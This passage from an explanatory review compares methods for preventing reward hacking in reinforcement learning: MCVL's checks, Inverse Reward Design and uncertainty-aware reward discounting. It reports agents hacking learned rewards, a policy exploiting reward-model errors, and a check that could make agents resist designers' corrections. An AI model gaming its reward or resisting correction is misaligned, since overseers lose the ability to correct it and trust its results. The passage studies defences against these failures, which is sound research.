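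In Tomato Watering, the check worked only because the researchers supplied a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes regardless of what the agent saw. In the other main experiments, they also used the environment's true dynamics to simulate the copies. A learned simulation worked just as well in Box Moving, the only task in which they tried one.

Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model after the initial training and trained an agent on its predictions, without the check. This agent matched the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks, which makes the check look less important. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward. It also hacked the reward in Tomato Watering, but it didn't have the accurate simulation there, so the comparison isn't fair. So the evidence that the check itself, and not just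 the clean data behind it, prevents hacking comes mainly from one gridworld, Absent Supervisor.

The frozen reward model did cause another problem in a single Ant run, the usual danger of maximising a learned reward. The policy exploited errors in the model until its predicted return was far above anything achievable, while its real performance collapsed.

Designers more commonly limit hacking by penalising an agent for moving away from a trusted policy. Using policies they had already trained, Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any penalty strength would rank the policy learned from the true reward above both the frozen policy and the hacking one. They did not test training with the penalty. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked in any of the ten runs. In Box Moving, a suitable strength existed in 0 to 60 per cent of runs, depending mainly on how the researchers turned the learned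 action values into policies. A penalty strong enough to rule out the hack often rules out the improvement too.

MCVL's checks take a lot of computation. With the standard gridworld settings, one check takes 10,000 training updates, as many as the agent's whole main training run, plus 1,200 simulated steps. Skipping the check for unsurprising rewards keeps the total manageable. Training took 1.8 times as long on Reacher (135 minutes instead of 75) and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah (272 minutes instead of 65).

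### Starting data without the hack

The check can detect a hack only if the reward model and Q have first learned from data that don't contain it. In Box Moving, an MCVL agent with no initial training hacked the reward just as an ordinary learner did. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 steps of initial training in the safe version, and all did after 300, even though most hadn't yet learned the best policy.

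Random exploration soon finds the hack in the gridworlds, so the researchers built a safe version of each task without it. For the robots, they used random movements in the full environment, because these movements rarely trigger the false reward.

Like demonstrations, such data record behaviour without the hack. But a demonstration is informative because an expert chose the actions, whereas the actions in these data can be random and the information comes from the accompanying rewards. Unlike IRL, MCVL doesn't infer anyone's goals from behaviour, so it still needs a reward function that is right in ordinary situations, but the agent can learn to perform far better than the behaviour in its starting data. Opryshko and colleagues suggest human demonstrations, simpler tasks and filtered records as other possible sources of starting data.

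Building a safe version is demanding because designers have to know about the hack to remove it, and in many cases they could then correct the reward directly. Random data avoid this problem only when the hack is hard to find by accident.

If the starting data already reward the wrong thing, the check will preserve the mistake. In the CoastRunners boat race, hitting targets earns points from the beginning, so the reward model would learn to score hitting them highly, and the check would not stop the boat from going in circles. The check could also block a correction if the designers later began to penalise hitting targets. A copy of the agent trained on that penalty would hit fewer targets and score lower under the old reward model, so the agent might discard the experience. The realistic agents of 2016 resist correction for the same reason.

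The check is also less reliable when the environment looks different from the starting data. In Absent Supervisor, the researchers increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, which changed only what the agent saw. The reward model's predictions became much less accurate, and the agent caught harmful experiences less consistently. Removing two walls after the initial training had a similar effect.

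### Treating a written reward as evidence

MCVL trusts the reward in its starting data. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated even a carefully written reward function as only a clue to what its designer wants. They assumed that a designer usually writes a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment the designer has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true return of the behaviour it produces there)

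A larger β means a more reliable designer. The program then infers which true rewards would explain the written reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, but a penalty would have made no difference on her maps. The robot therefore treats reward functions with and without the penalty as equally likely, and plans for the worst case among the likely ones.

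Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A direct route takes four steps and crosses lava, while a detour takes eight and avoids it. The direct route scores 6 if lava is harmless and −14 if the robot loses 20 points for crossing it. The detour scores 2 either way. The robot takes the detour because its worst case is better.

The method is closely related to IRL. One version computes how a robot would behave in Alice's test environment under her written reward, then runs maximum-entropy IRL as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

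In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even without a lava detector. The method also reduced a form of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings during design, but one later registered lava as the target. Robots using the method went to a target that both sensors identified. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. For robots using the method, the sorting made it harder to infer a reward that fitted the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

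Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask its designer about such cases. In Box Moving, a robot that planned this way would probably avoid an unfamiliar cell that gave a reward of 5, whether the cell was at the bottom or the top, whereas MCVL accepts the harmless one. But MCVL can reject a false reward only after encountering it, which is too late if the encounter is with lava.

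### Discounting a reward when estimates disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning sign. The agent keeps five separate estimates of Q, and three annotators rate the reward for each action. It chooses the action with the highest value of

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ_m measures how much they disagree, and σ_h measures how much the annotators disagree. With Singha's settings, λ is 2 and both α and β are 0.5, so the agent divides μ by 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with an average value of 4 and a total disagreement of 1 scores 2. An action with an average value of 3 and a disagreement of 0.2 scores 2.5, so the agent prefers it.

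The main test was a grid of 100 squares with a goal that gave a reward of 10 and three traps that gave a false reward of 4. In the last 100 runs of training, the agent visited traps 274 times on average, compared with about 4,290 for an ordinary learner, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. But its average reward was only 1.23, while walking straight to the goal would earn about 8. The agent therefore seems to have learned to avoid most of the traps without reliably reaching the goal. Training also took two to three times as much computation as with a single estimate.

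The annotators were simulated, and Singha made one of them much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so their disagreement partly marked the traps in advance. In a smaller grid, the agent still did fairly well without the annotators. Using only the disagreement between its own estimates, it visited the trap about 4 times, compared with 16 for an ordinary learner and almost none for the full method. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

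Disagreement among the estimates is also a poor warning when a false reward is consistent. The cell in Box Moving gives a reward of 5 every time, so five estimates trained on it would soon agree. Singha acknowledges that the estimates can agree on a false reward, and relies on the annotators to keep disagreeing when the estimates agree.
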